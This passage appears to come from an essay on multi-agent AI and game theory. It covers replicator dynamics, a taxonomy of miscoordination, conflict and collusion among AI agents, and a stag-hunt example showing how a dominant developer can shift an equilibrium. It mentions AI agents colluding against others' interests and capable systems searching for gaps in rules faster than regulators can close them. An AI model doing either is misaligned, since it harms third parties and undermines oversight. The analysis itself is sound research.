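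Part of the coherence argument still holds when the environment is made of other agents. Under the replicator equation, a strategy that earns less than some other strategy against every opponent dies out, as cooperation does in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. But many strategies are not dominated, and a strategy's success is little evidence of how the agents using it work internally. For example, the payoffs in a stable Hawk–Dove population don't show whether individual animals vary their behaviour. Payoffs also can't distinguish strategies that differ only in situations that never arise.

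### Choosing the equilibrium

In a 2025 review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Lewis Hammond and colleagues distinguished three kinds of risk from interacting AI agents: miscoordination, where agents with the same aims fail to act together; conflict between agents with different aims; and collusion against others' interests. The underlying causes they list include selection pressures and feedback between systems that adapt to each other.

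Each of these failures needs a different remedy. Agents whose only problem is miscoordination may just need a shared convention, because none of them gains by breaking it once the others follow it. Reducing conflict usually requires changing the payoffs or making promises binding. But the tools that reduce conflict can also support collusion. The contracts that helped language models cooperate in a social dilemma would also help sellers keep a promise to charge high prices.

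Trivedi and colleagues argue that competition produces cooperation without design only if agents deal repeatedly with partners they can identify, reputations work, and selection acts before the damage accumulates. They are responding to people who expect cooperation to emerge because users and regulators will abandon systems that don't cooperate. AI agents may be anonymous, and their owners can retrain them or hide behind other companies, so these conditions may not hold. Trivedi and colleagues therefore want developers to design the agents together with institutions such as reputation systems, bidding rules and scoring criteria that change as the agents learn. The rules would need regular revision, because a capable system can search for gaps in them faster than a regulator can close them.

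They also define a deployment's equilibrium selection risk as the welfare lost when it moves a population from one equilibrium to another. This loss depends on how one measures welfare. If two groups move from payoffs of 5 and 5 to 10 and 2, total welfare rises by 2, but the worse-off group loses 3. The definition doesn't cover populations that keep cycling without reaching an equilibrium.

Even without new rules, a developer may be able to choose an equilibrium by updating many agents at once. In the earlier stag hunt, each of 20 agents hunts once with each of the others. If all of them hunt hare and one developer runs 16 of them, it can switch those 16 to stag. Each then has 15 stag-hunting partners and earns 60 instead of 57, so the change lasts, and the other four agents gain by following. A developer with only 12 agents can't do this, because each would earn only 44 after switching.

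Destroying the better equilibrium takes far fewer agents than restoring it, because a developer that switches just five of 20 stag hunters to hare has the same effect as five simultaneous mistakes. Many small developers could therefore destroy it by accident, but only a dominant one could restore it alone. To restore it, smaller developers would need an agreement or a rule that changed the payoffs. A dominant developer could also choose an equilibrium that suited itself, and the other agents' owners would have no say.
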